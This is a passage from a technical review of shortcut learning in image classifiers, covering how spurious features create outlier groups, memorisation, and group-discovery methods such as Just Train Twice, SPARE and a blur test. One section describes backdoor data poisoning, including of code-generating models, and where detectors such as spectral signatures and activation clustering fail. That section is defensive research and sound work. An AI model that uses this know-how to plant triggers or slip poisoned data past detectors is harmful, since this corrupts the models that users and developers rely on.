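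Yang and colleagues' Corollary 4.2 is the general form of this result. If each majority group has at least *K* examples and each minority group has at most *k*, the spurious feature moves the outputs of a class's two groups in opposite directions, each by at least the feature's squared size times (*K* − *k*)/(total number of examples). Apart from the noise, this holds with high probability for nearly all training examples early in training. More steps during this period don't separate the groups more clearly, because the common factor multiplies the noise as well as the features.

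A class's outputs can form more than two groups. A positive example with a third background, one that is rare and equally common in both classes, would score 0.5, between the aligned and conflicting groups. With several classes, the conflicting examples of one class also split into groups according to which other class their spurious feature usually accompanies.

A second shortcut can split the class further. Suppose that another spurious feature has the same size and the same 95% alignment with the label as the first, and varies independently of it within each class. Positive examples then score 4.1 if both features align with the label, 0.5 if one conflicts with it and −3.1 if both do. These three scores cover four groups, because an example scores 0.5 whichever of the two features conflicts.

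### When the group falls on the wrong side

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for the conflicting group to be worse off than if the network had learned nothing:

spurious strength × (2*a* − 1) > core strength

Here *a* is the share of examples that are aligned, so 2*a* − 1 is the aligned share minus the conflicting share. With strengths of 4 and 1 and *a* = 0.95, the left side is 3.6 and the condition holds, as it would for any aligned share above 62.5%.

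Fazla and Hashemi use the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−margin). Expected margins start at zero, where this loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The core feature raises every margin at a rate of half its strength. The spurious feature raises aligned margins and lowers conflicting ones at a rate of half its strength times (2*a* − 1). In the example, these rates are 0.5 and 1.8, the same as the contributions from Yang and colleagues' formula. If the condition above holds, aligned examples have losses below log 2 for an initial period, while conflicting examples have losses above it.

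The agreement is reassuring because the two derivations differ. Yang and colleagues use a squared loss and a network of finite width. Fazla and Hashemi assume an extremely wide network whose score is the sum of two parts, one receiving only the core feature and the other only the spurious feature. Both analyses, however, treat early training as nearly linear.

A shortcut can cause errors even if the condition fails. If the squared size of the spurious feature is reduced to 1, aligned examples of the positive class score 0.95 on average and conflicting ones 0.05, so both averages are on the correct side of zero. With the original noise, though, about 46% of conflicting examples would still score below zero, compared with 2% of aligned ones, and the score distribution would have no second hump to reveal the problem.

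Fazla and Hashemi also let the strengths vary between examples, which explains why the outlier group tends to miss conflicting examples with a faint misleading feature or an especially clear core feature (here, the bird). For instance, in a dataset otherwise like the original example, a conflicting image whose background is a quarter of the usual size would score 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, and its loss would fall from the start.

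To check the condition, they trained a linear model on synthetic data while varying the aligned share and the ratio of the strengths. The highest loss among conflicting examples changed where the condition predicts. They also trained a standard image network on Waterbirds. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), they tested it on whole images of landbirds on land, on the birds alone, and on the backgrounds alone. Its scores for the backgrounds settled much sooner than those for the birds.

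### The end of the linear phase

The scores cannot keep growing at a constant rate, because the squared loss penalises scores that overshoot the labels of +1 and −1. Yang and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 describes the point at which the nearly linear network has fitted the data as well as it can. It compares the features by their noise-to-signal ratios, which are the standard deviation of the noise along a feature divided by the feature's size. For aligned examples, again leaving out small terms:

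core contribution ≤ √2 × (spurious noise-to-signal ratio) / (core noise-to-signal ratio)

The theorem requires that the classes be balanced and that the conflicting groups make up a vanishing share of the data. When the spurious feature's ratio is much smaller than the core feature's, the spurious feature almost entirely determines the score of aligned examples, even though the core feature predicts the class better.

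In the worked example, the ratios are 0.25 and 0.5, so the bound is 0.71. This is too loose to show that the shortcut dominates, because the target for the whole score is only 1. Solving the least-squares problem directly gives a core contribution of 0.36 and a spurious contribution of 0.51. In the positive class, aligned examples therefore score 0.87 on average, and conflicting examples score −0.15.

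The distance between the humps has meanwhile shrunk from 4.9 to 3.3 standard deviations, too little for a separate second hump. It shrinks because the conflicting examples pull the weights towards the core feature once their errors are large compared with those of the other examples. If conflicting examples were too rare to have any influence, the contributions would be 0.18 and 0.73, and the humps would still be five standard deviations apart. With a noticeable share of conflicting examples, the split can be clearest in the first steps of training.

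### Evidence from real networks

The proofs rely on assumptions that image datasets violate. They require features that are orthogonal, meaning that they share no common pattern, and a network that stays close to a linear one. They also require more training examples than there are values in an input, but Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, and networks usually receive each one as about 150,000 numbers. The case for applying the theory to such datasets therefore rests on experiments.

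The clearest examples come from a five-class version of Colored MNIST in which 99.5% of the training digits in each class have that class's colour. Yang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on it. Up to the second epoch, colour almost entirely determined the network's scores for the majority group. Digits whose colour conflicted with their class were already separate from those whose colour matched, and conflicting digits of different colours were separate from each other, as the theory predicts. Yang and colleagues also compared a two-layer network with its linear approximation and found the two close even on inputs that contained only the colour or only the digit.

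The evidence for larger networks is less direct. Yang and colleagues turned the theory into a method called SPARE, which trains a network for an epoch or two and then clusters its outputs within each class. It chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when examples are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. SPARE then trains on samples weighted towards the smaller clusters. On Waterbirds, the silhouette scores were 0.89 and 0.76 for the two classes, and worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% with standard training to 91.6% with SPARE. On the celebrity photographs, it rose from 47.7% to 90.3%.

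Such gains are good evidence that the clusters at least partly matched the true groups. But the researchers used validation images with known groups to choose the epoch at which to cluster, and on the celebrity photographs they clustered embeddings because that worked better than clustering scores.

The researchers also tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of nine broad classes with no known shortcut. By the eighth epoch, the insect class had split into a cluster of 18,974 training images that the network classified almost perfectly and a cluster of 7,026 that it classified with 36% accuracy. Attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a decision, suggested that the shortcut was green leaves. The network mistook many images of frogs for insects. The researchers then labelled backgrounds by hand and found that SPARE's clusters recovered 92.8% of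 the minority examples.

Yet all nine classes split this way, into one cluster with an accuracy of at least 99% and another with an accuracy between 9% and 64%. Clustering a network's outputs will usually separate images that are easy for it to classify from those that are hard, whatever makes them hard. Connecting the insect clusters with leaves required the attribution maps and the hand labels.

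The formula also predicts that, if land and water features are equally large, a network trained on Waterbirds should do worst on waterbirds on land. Land backgrounds accompany 3,442 more landbirds than waterbirds, while water backgrounds accompany only 873 more waterbirds than landbirds, so land pushes the score about four times as hard as water. The overall surplus of landbirds adds to this effect. Kumar's network did do worst on that group, but *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite order for a similar network, with 57.0% accuracy on waterbirds on land and 35.7% on landbirds on water. The prediction that conflicting groups do worse than aligned ones is much more reliable than any prediction of which conflicting group does worst.

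Accounts also differ somewhat on how early the split appears. In Yang and colleagues' model, it is present from the first step because the initial scores are exactly zero. Ordinary networks start with small random scores, which can hide a small shift. In the XOR model, a network also needs time to learn the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar warn that anyone using a network's early mistakes to identify the conflicting group should wait at least until the network has learned the shortcut, because before then the mistakes may match the group poorly.

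Large training steps can also disrupt the smooth growth of the gap that the theory predicts. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* describes a network trained on Colored MNIST with a high learning rate, in which a single large update reset a neuron's growing reliance on colour. Misclassified conflicting examples presumably drove the update.

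### Memorisation hides the group

A network can reduce its loss on the conflicting examples by learning the core feature better or by memorising them individually. If it memorises them, the group disappears from the training results but still appears on new data.

Suppose that inputs in the worked example have 1,000 values, so the squared length of one example's noise is about 250. Adding 0.01 times a conflicting positive example's noise to the weights raises that example's score by 2.5, from −1.3 to 1.2. The same change moves any other example's score by only about 0.08, up or down at random, because independent noise vectors are nearly orthogonal. Repeating this for all 50 conflicting examples would classify most of them correctly. For new examples, it would widen the humps slightly but leave their centres at 2.3 and −1.3.

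*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) proves an extreme version of this for a linear classifier. The inputs contain a core feature, a stronger spurious feature and many noise values specific to each example. As the training set grows, and with a very weak penalty on large weights, the classifier gets every training example right. On new data, its predictions almost always follow the spurious feature, so it gets aligned examples right and conflicting ones wrong.

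When Bayat and colleagues remove the example-specific noise, the same classifier learns to rely on the core feature alone and classifies new examples correctly. In a simulation where the spurious feature was aligned with the label in 90% of cases, the classifier learned that feature first, then shifted to the core feature because it had no other way to fit the exceptions. They conclude that spurious correlations do not always harm generalisation by themselves, and that the harm comes from their combination with memorisation.

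That is too strong as a general account, because LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR network fails on conflicting examples for a long time even though it cannot memorise any. Memorisation explains why the failure can become permanent and why the training loss no longer reveals it. Sagawa and colleagues' network fits this description, since it was almost perfect on its worst group in training but only 60% accurate in testing. That result also shows that the theorem overstates the failure, as real networks still get many new conflicting examples right.

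You et al. looked for where the memorisation takes place in a standard image network trained on Waterbirds. For each group, they identified the channels with the largest loss gradients, meaning those where a small change would most affect the group's loss. (A channel is a set of weights that responds to one pattern across the image, and the paper calls it a neuron.) They then zeroed up to three of these channels and measured accuracy on the training images again.

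Accuracy changed by at most 2.15 percentage points in the aligned groups but by up to 11.96 points in the conflicting ones. The 11.96-point change equals 22 of the 184 images of landbirds on water, only 88 of which the intact network had classified correctly. Replacing the selected channels with random values had similar effects.

When You and colleagues altered the same channels, accuracy on conflicting test images stayed relatively stable, unlike accuracy on the conflicting training images. This suggests that the channels hold information about particular training images. Conflicting examples tend to have small margins, so almost any damage to the network should change more of the decisions on them, but that should make the test images just as fragile as the training images. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a related pattern on the celebrity photographs, where changing the decision on a minority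 example required removing fewer neurons than for a majority example.

However, the channels cannot hold everything the network memorised. Without them, the network still correctly classified most of the conflicting landbirds it had got right before. It had also not memorised the group thoroughly, since it misclassified 52% of these landbirds in training.

You et al. then fine-tuned networks to produce similar embeddings with and without the suspected neurons. Worst-group accuracy rose by about 17 points on Waterbirds and 11 on the celebrity photographs. With a different type of network, the gains were 24 and 9 points. They take this as support for the role of memorisation. But, as they acknowledge, the procedure also gives more weight to examples that are difficult for the network, and that alone could raise worst-group accuracy.

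### Groups in the embeddings

The split can also appear in embeddings. When a network trains for a long time on balanced data, the final embeddings of each class often contract towards their average, and the class averages spread out evenly. Researchers call this neural collapse. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* that a shortcut disturbs it. They trained networks for 500 epochs on two versions of CIFAR-10, one unbiased and one in which all but 5% of the examples had the type of image corruption paired with their class.

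On the unbiased version, the embeddings collapsed as expected. On the biased one, training had two stages. For about 60 epochs, accuracy on aligned examples rose quickly and the embeddings began to contract. The loss on conflicting examples then fell, eventually to zero, but test accuracy on such examples stayed low and the contraction stalled. According to Wang and colleagues, this happened because the network had built its feature space around the corruptions in the first stage, and a few conflicting examples could not undo that.

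A small group can greatly increase the variance of its class's scores because it lies so far from the rest of the class. In the original worked example, conflicting examples are only 5% of each class, yet the gap between the humps adds 0.62 to the variance, more than the 0.53 from noise. The 0.62 would remain even if each hump shrank to a single point.

Collapse may be rare in practice. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) measured the spread of embeddings within classes on Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs and two text datasets, and found that collapse did not seem to occur within the usual number of epochs. Wang and colleagues' two stages may describe long training runs better than typical ones. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues also found that retraining only a network's last layer on held-out data improves worst-group accuracy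 mainly because the groups in that data are better balanced, although they had expected collapse to explain the improvement.

Hill and colleagues also note that, when collapse does occur, earlier work has found it only in the training examples. Held-out data is therefore the better place to look for outlier groups, because neither collapse nor memorisation can hide them there.

Even on held-out data, a group in the embeddings is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a group in the scores. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of Waterbirds images that a trained network places close together because their backgrounds match, although the birds look quite different. They found similar pairs using CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text. So an embedding can group images by background even if a classifier doesn't use the background to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

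## What counts as an outlier group and what else can produce one

An outlier group is a set of examples whose outputs, embeddings or explanations lie close together and away from most of their class. A shortcut can produce such a group, but so can wrong labels, rare kinds of examples and unfamiliar inputs. A practical definition must therefore specify how to find the group without assuming its cause.

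### Finding a group in practice

An analyst first chooses a space for comparing examples. Scores and losses give one number per example and are easy to plot, but two examples can have the same score for different reasons. Embeddings preserve more differences, including some that don't affect the decision. Explanations, such as attribution maps, can separate examples that the network classified for different reasons.

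The analyst then divides the examples into clusters, either by class or with a clustering algorithm, and flags the members of each cluster that lie beyond a threshold. A common choice is:

threshold = median + *k* × MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their median, and *k* sets how strict the threshold is. The table applies the formula with *k* = 3 to invented data. Each data value is the distance of an image's embedding from the centre of its cluster.

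| Images | Distances | Median | MAD | Threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 9, 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 9 and 10 |
| Waterbirds | 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20 | 14 | 3 | 23 | none |
| All 18 pooled | both rows above | 9.5 | 6.5 | 29 | none |

The landbirds at 9 and 10 are far from the rest of their cluster, but they lie almost exactly at the median of the pooled data because the waterbirds vary so much more. They exceed only the threshold computed from landbirds alone. A threshold of the landbirds' mean plus three standard deviations would miss both images, because they inflate the mean and standard deviation enough to raise it to 13.3. The flagged images form a group only if they are also close to each other, since two images can be equally far from the centre in opposite directions.

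*DECOR* (Stanley Jothiraj, Karunanidhi and Eichmeyer, 2025) uses per-cluster thresholds on images of defects in silicon wafers. A network reduces each image to 128 numbers that stay the same when the wafer is rotated, and a clustering algorithm sorts the images without needing a preset number of clusters. Within each cluster, two methods score how unusual each image is. An isolation forest cuts the space at random until each example is alone, which takes fewer cuts for an outlier. The local outlier factor compares the density of examples around a point with the density around its neighbours. The pipeline flags an image only if both scores exceed the cluster's median-and-MAD threshold. *DECOR* gives accuracy figures for the clusters but none for the outliers.

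This pipeline is better at finding isolated outliers than groups of them. For a cluster of *N* examples, the local outlier factor uses about √*N* neighbours, within preset limits. In a class of 500 with 25 conflicting examples, that means 22 neighbours, but each conflicting example may have 24 close neighbours in its own group. The local outlier factor would then treat these examples as normal, and because both methods must agree, the pipeline would miss the whole group. The number of neighbours should therefore exceed the size of the group the analyst wants to find. A clustering algorithm can also put the group in its own cluster. No threshold within that cluster will then flag the group, so the analyst has to compare whole clusters.

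### Majority cues and minority cues

Shortcuts produce outlier groups in two opposite ways. With a majority cue, most of the class carries the spurious feature and the outliers lack or contradict it, as in Waterbirds. With a minority cue, only a small part of the class carries the feature, and the network classifies those examples by a separate rule, as with the horse photographs that have a source tag in the corner.

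*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a majority cue in a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. The cue was a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, which was present in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test data. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors had noticed that cases without drains were very common among those it missed.

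Error rates are much less helpful with a minority cue, because the cue usually predicts the correct class. Suppose 50 of 500 horse photographs carry a tag, and the network classifies 49 of those correctly but only 405 of the other 450. Accuracy is 98% with the tag and 90% without it, so a search for low-accuracy groups would rank the tagged photographs last. The shortcut causes errors only when the tag is missing from a horse photograph or appears on a photograph of something else.

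A small group can score well above the overall average when it has an easy cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a model to distinguish abnormal from normal X-rays of limbs and joints. Its AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.98 for images with metal hardware, though only 11% of the abnormal images showed any. Hardware counts as an abnormality in that dataset, so the model was not using a shortcut, but a spurious cue could have produced the same figures.

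Finding a minority cue requires flagging unusually high scores as well as low ones. If a tag with a squared size of 20 appears on those 50 horses and on none of 500 images in the other class, then by the formula for early training it would add 1.0 to a core contribution of 0.5. The tagged horses would score 1.5 and the others 0.5. The network's scores may level off later in training, but explanations can still reveal the difference between the tagged and untagged horses.

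Kage and Andreadis (2021), in *Class Introspection*, tested this idea by merging the handwritten digits 1 and 8 into a single class. They trained a small network, which was 97.9% accurate, and mapped how much each pixel contributed to each decision. Clustering the maps within each predicted class separated the merged digits, but clustering the images themselves did not, even after Kage and Andreadis tried many settings. They warn that their method is poorly suited to complex photographs, and that a person still has to judge which of the resulting subclasses matter.

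### When a shortcut leaves no outliers

A network can rely completely on a cue without producing an outlier group if every example carries a cue that matches its class, as in the stars and moons experiment. The absence of outliers is therefore not evidence that a model is sound.

A nearly perfect correlation has much the same effect. If 99.9% of examples are aligned, a test set of 1,000 will contain about one conflicting example, which no method can distinguish from any other unusual example. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that strengthening the correlation between a shortcut and the label made the shortcut more available to the network. A stronger correlation therefore makes the shortcut easier to learn while also shrinking the outlier group.

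Researchers can make an outlier group visible by changing how often the spurious correlation holds in the test data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) used training sets in which 95% of examples followed a spurious correlation, and test sets that kept, balanced or reversed it.

Balancing the test data makes errors easier to measure but can stop an outlier threshold from working. In the earlier worked example, aligned examples of the positive class scored about 2.3 and conflicting ones about −1.3. If the two groups were equally common, the median would be about 0.5 and the MAD about 1.8, so a threshold of three MADs would flag almost nothing. In balanced data, it is therefore better to look for two clusters than for a minority far from the rest. If the correlation were reversed in the test data, the aligned examples would be the outliers.

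### Groups with other causes

A matching outlier group in another class is a useful sign of a shortcut. In Waterbirds, for example, both classes contain images whose background conflicts with the label. A rare subclass or a batch of wrong labels would not normally produce such a pair. However, the second group may be rare or missing in the data. For example, a hospital may have few X-rays that show a chest drain without a collapsed lung.

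Mislabelled examples are the hardest to distinguish by the network's behaviour alone. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tracked whether a network's predictions matched the given labels during training. The predictions usually matched throughout for easy images, matched some of the time for hard but correctly labelled images, and persistently disagreed with the labels for mislabelled images. Prediction uncertainty alone could not reliably separate a mole mislabelled as melanoma from a correctly labelled mole that was hard to classify.

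Persistent disagreement can have several causes. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) suggested that examples on which a model stays unconfident might be mislabelled, while *Understanding Out-of-distribution* (2021) hypothesised that a model would also stay unconfident on inputs unlike its training data. Examples that conflict with the shortcut can also cause persistent disagreement, because the shortcut keeps pointing to the wrong class. The best check is to have someone who knows the subject judge whether the labels in a sample are right.

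Rare but valid subclasses are one form of what Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call hidden stratification, in which a class contains unrecognised subsets that can affect a model's performance. Their model for hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those in one part of the bone, which made up 13% of cases. A model can also do badly on a common subset. Degenerative joint disease accounted for 43% of the abnormal limb X-rays, but the model's AUC for it was only 0.76. The disease's visible signs are subtle, and the training labels marked just 60% of such cases as abnormal.

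Oakden-Rayner and colleagues include spurious correlations among the causes of hidden stratification, so a shortcut group is one kind of hidden subset. What its members share helps to distinguish it from other kinds. A group that shares a chest drain suggests a shortcut, because the drain is part of the treatment, whereas the position of a fracture is part of the injury that the model should detect. Someone has to recognise the shared property to apply this test, and available records may not help. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that the subsets on which medical models fail often don't match the information most readily available to developers.

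A conflicting example, such as a waterbird on land, combines familiar parts in an unusual way. In an embedding, it may lie close to the landbirds, whereas an input unlike the training data should lie far from every class. However, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), distance-based methods catch stark outliers but struggle with subtle differences in how an image was taken. A small distance therefore doesn't rule out an unfamiliar scanner.

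Difficult images tend to be scattered through their class rather than grouped together. People often find them difficult too, for example because a bird is small or a fracture is faint. If a person can easily classify the flagged images but the network consistently gets them wrong, difficulty is a poor explanation for the errors.

### Cues planted by an attacker

An attacker can create an outlier group deliberately by poisoning the training data. In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some training images and labels them as a target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns almost any image with the trigger to the target class. The trigger is a minority cue. The network's predictions on the poisoned training images match their recorded labels, so its training errors don't reveal the attack.

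Two methods from 2018 look for poisoned examples in embeddings. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take the embeddings of all the training images with a given label, subtract their average, and find the direction in which they vary most. Each image then gets a score:

outlier score = (distance from the class average along that direction)²

The method removes the images with the highest scores. It should work if the poisoned images are numerous enough and far enough away to determine the direction of greatest variation. Tran and colleagues prove that this is guaranteed when:

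(distance between the clean and poisoned averages)² ≥ 6 × σ² / ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half, and σ² is the largest variance of either set of embeddings in any direction. At ε = 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. This condition is often stricter than necessary. In the worked example, a single cut separated the humps well even though they were less than five standard deviations apart.

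Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding poisoned images equal in number to 5% or 10% of a 5,000-image class. One round of removal left ten or fewer poisoned images in 14 of the 16 main tests, and 57 in the worst. The method requires an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and removes 1.5 times that many images, so it also discards some clean ones. They also merged cats and dogs into one class to see whether natural variety would hide the poisoned images. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight tests that targeted this class.

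Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced the other method, activation clustering, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They reasoned that a network gives poisoned and clean examples the same label for different reasons, so the activations in its last hidden layer should differ. The method reduces each example's activations in that layer to ten numbers, then splits each class into two clusters. In tests on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, it separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly.

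Because the algorithm always returns two clusters, it also splits clean classes. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the clusters' sizes. In most tests where 15% of a class was poisoned, the split was 15% to 85%, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30% to 70%. They found it more reliable to retrain the network without a cluster and see how it classified the removed examples. Clean examples mostly received their recorded labels, while poisoned ones mostly received the label of their original class. However, this check could also flag correctly labeled conflicting examples as poisoned. A network retrained without waterbirds on land would probably classify many of them as landbirds.

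### Planted and natural cues

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no method can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without further assumptions. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and left the labels unchanged. After a network was trained on this data, adding a hat to other images pushed its predictions towards "cat". The altered photographs were plausible and correctly labelled, so there was no obvious reason for a detector to flag them.

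Features that no one planted can behave like triggers, so an attacker may not need to alter the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers had a similar effect for deer on CIFAR-10.

Every detector must therefore rely on an assumption that an attacker might violate. Spectral signatures and activation clustering rely on poisoned examples lying apart from clean ones in the embeddings. Other methods rely on the trigger being small, or on poisoned examples not helping the network classify clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the network's output on other examples with it.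 They justify the assumption by noting that any stronger feature would make a better trigger.

To estimate this strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each attack. Across eight attacks, their scores ranked a random poisoned example above a random clean one 74% to 96% of the time. In one case, the assumption failed at first because half of the poisoned images were enough to install the backdoor fully, so adding another had almost no effect. They solved this by training on smaller subsets.

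The argument rests on examples rather than a formal proof of impossibility, but it is convincing about what a dataset alone can reveal. Records of who supplied each image could help establish whether someone planted a cue. The cue's origin matters less for diagnosing shortcuts, since a method that finds planted cues may also find natural ones. For the same reason, an alarm from such a method is not in itself evidence of an attack.

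### How well the detectors hold up

*RPP* (2026) tested both 2018 methods against ten attacks and found that their success depends heavily on the type of attack. Spectral signatures found 93% of the poisoned examples when the trigger was a simple patch, but only 12% in the hardest case. Activation clustering found between 9% and 98%. In its worst case it also flagged 27% of clean examples, so a flagged example was less likely to be poisoned than one picked at random.

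Attacks without an explicit trigger are also hard to detect. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) applied spectral signatures to models that write code. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 score was 0.34 out of 1. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned.

The size of the group also affects whether a defence detects it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several defences on images and found that all of them did worse as the poisoned share of the data fell, down to 0.1%. Very large groups can also be missed. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, found that activation clustering caught over 99% of poisoned chest X-rays but none of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images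 when the attacker had altered 10% of the dataset. Those images were all in one class and made up half of it. Tamang's version flags a cluster only if it contains at most 35% of its class, which probably explains the failure.

Spectral signatures failed on the same data, with an AUC of 0.55. Tamang doesn't explain why, but the scoring formula suggests a reason. If a share ε of a class is poisoned, the class average lies a fraction ε of the way from the clean average to the poisoned one. Along the line between those two averages, the squared distance to the class average is proportional to ε² for a typical clean image and (1 − ε)² for a typical poisoned one. The ratio of the poisoned score to the clean score is therefore about 100 when ε is 9%, 4 when ε is 33%, and 1 when ε is 50%. Tamang's AUCs at those shares were 0.93, 0.81 and 0.55, which fits this explanation.

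Tamang also tested the clustering method on clean data. It flagged none of the X-rays, but in two of five runs on CIFAR-10 it flagged about 3% of the images. Tamang suggests that some networks may have separated natural subclasses or near-duplicate images. The five runs differed only by chance, so a group that appears in one trained network but not another deserves some suspicion.

The broadest recent comparison is in *SCR*, where Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing detectors against up to twelve attacks on three image datasets. On each dataset, every detector failed against at least one attack, either finding less than 80% of the poison or not identifying the poisoned class. One of the detectors, a stronger version of spectral signatures, was given the target class and the number of poisoned images in advance, but still found only about 66% of the poison on average on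 two of the datasets.

Their own method, also called SCR, found over 99.5% on average on each dataset and wrongly flagged less than 2% of clean images. It uses 30 trusted images per class. For each training image, it finds the weighted average of the trusted images' embeddings that is closest to the image's own embedding and subtracts it, leaving a remainder that the trusted embeddings can't reproduce. SCR then looks for a shift shared by many remainders in a class.

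Two further experiments show why the shared shift matters. When Yang, Huang and colleagues scored images by the size of the remainder and ignored its direction, the share of poisoned images they found fell to 70% on CIFAR-10 and to 16% and 25% on the other datasets, because many clean images are also far from the trusted ones, but in different directions. SCR also examines only classes whose shared shift is unusually large compared with other classes. Without that step, it wrongly flagged 47% to 63% of clean images, because even the images in a clean class happen to vary together along some direction.

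SCR has worked against planted triggers but may not work on natural shortcuts. A background that splits every class, as in Waterbirds, could produce a similar shift in all of them, so no class would stand out. If the trusted images include both backgrounds, the weighted averages can reproduce the background, and subtracting them would remove the difference the analyst needs to see.

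## Finding outlier groups when the shortcut is unknown

A developer who does not know which spurious feature a network uses cannot sort examples into aligned and conflicting ones. The developer has to find groups using the network's outputs, its embeddings or explanations of its decisions. All three kinds of method can find groups that the network misclassifies, but they differ in whether they can also find examples that it classifies correctly only because of the shortcut.

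### Errors and losses

If a network mostly follows a spurious feature, its errors should contain far more than their share of conflicting examples. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how many more. Suppose that a share *a* of the examples is aligned, and that the network's decision departs from the spurious feature with probability ε. Then:

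conflicting share of errors = (1 − ε)(1 − *a*) / (ε*a* + (1 − ε)(1 − *a*))

With *a* = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, conflicting examples make up 5% of the data but 72% of the errors. Their share of the errors falls quickly as the network makes more errors of other kinds, reaching 17% at ε = 0.2.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known method of this type in *Just Train Twice*. They train a standard network for a limited number of epochs and record which training examples it misclassifies. They then train a second network on data in which each misclassified example appears many times and every other example once. The first network must stop training early, because it would otherwise memorise the exceptions and leave no errors to record. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% with standard training to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for a method that used the true group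 of every training image.

The recorded errors are a rougher guide to the shortcut than this gain suggests. Liu and colleagues' figures for each group imply an error set of about 257 images. It contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 70 of the 184 landbirds on water, but also about 135 waterbirds on water, whose background agrees with their class. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network misclassified these because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training set. Repeating these images still helped the second network, since leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points. But they make the shortcut harder to identify, because more than half of the images in the error set do not conflict with it.

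When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The first network is therefore useful for estimating which groups need more weight, even if the images it selects from each group are somewhat arbitrary.

The main weakness is that someone must choose when to stop training the first network. On Waterbirds the method worked well if that network trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and worse outside that range. Liu and colleagues found the range using validation images with known groups. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%. A few group labels are enough. Worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. But to label any image by group, a developer must already know what the spurious feature is.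 SPARE, which clusters early outputs, has the same problem.

Garg and colleagues avoid group labels by training the network itself to split each class. After a first round of training, they assign the training examples it misclassified to a "hard" branch of their class and the rest to an "easy" branch. The network then learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and repeating these steps can make a deeper tree. They choose the depth using the lowest validation accuracy among the predicted branches. The hard branches received 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men in the celebrity photographs, but only 47% of one minority group in a dataset of skin lesions. Unlike an error set, the finished tree can assign a new image to a branch without the image's label.

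### Blurring the training images

Kumar uses the sensitivity of memorised decisions to blurring to find the conflicting examples at the end of training, when errors no longer give them away. The test takes a trained network and proceeds as follows:

1. Blur every training image with a filter 21 pixels wide, about a tenth of the image's width. This removes fine detail but preserves colour and coarse structure.
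2. Classify both the original and the blurred image.
3. Flag the image if the predicted class changes.
4. Divide each class into flagged and unflagged images, and retrain from the original starting weights while sampling the resulting sets equally often.

The test needs no group labels, no stopping point and no threshold, since the predicted class either changes or stays the same. On Waterbirds it flagged 462 training images, of which 169 (36.6%, its precision) belonged to the two conflicting groups. Those 169 were 70.4% of all the conflicting images (its recall). Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for the same procedure with true group labels.

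By the counts above, the error set of Liu and colleagues contained about 49% of the conflicting images, with a precision of about 46%. The blur test finds more of these images but also raises more false alarms. The two studies trained their networks differently, however, so their results are not directly comparable. False alarms do little harm in retraining, where they only make some aligned images appear more often. They matter more to a person looking through the flagged images for a common feature, since nearly two out of three images flagged by the blur test have the usual background for their class.

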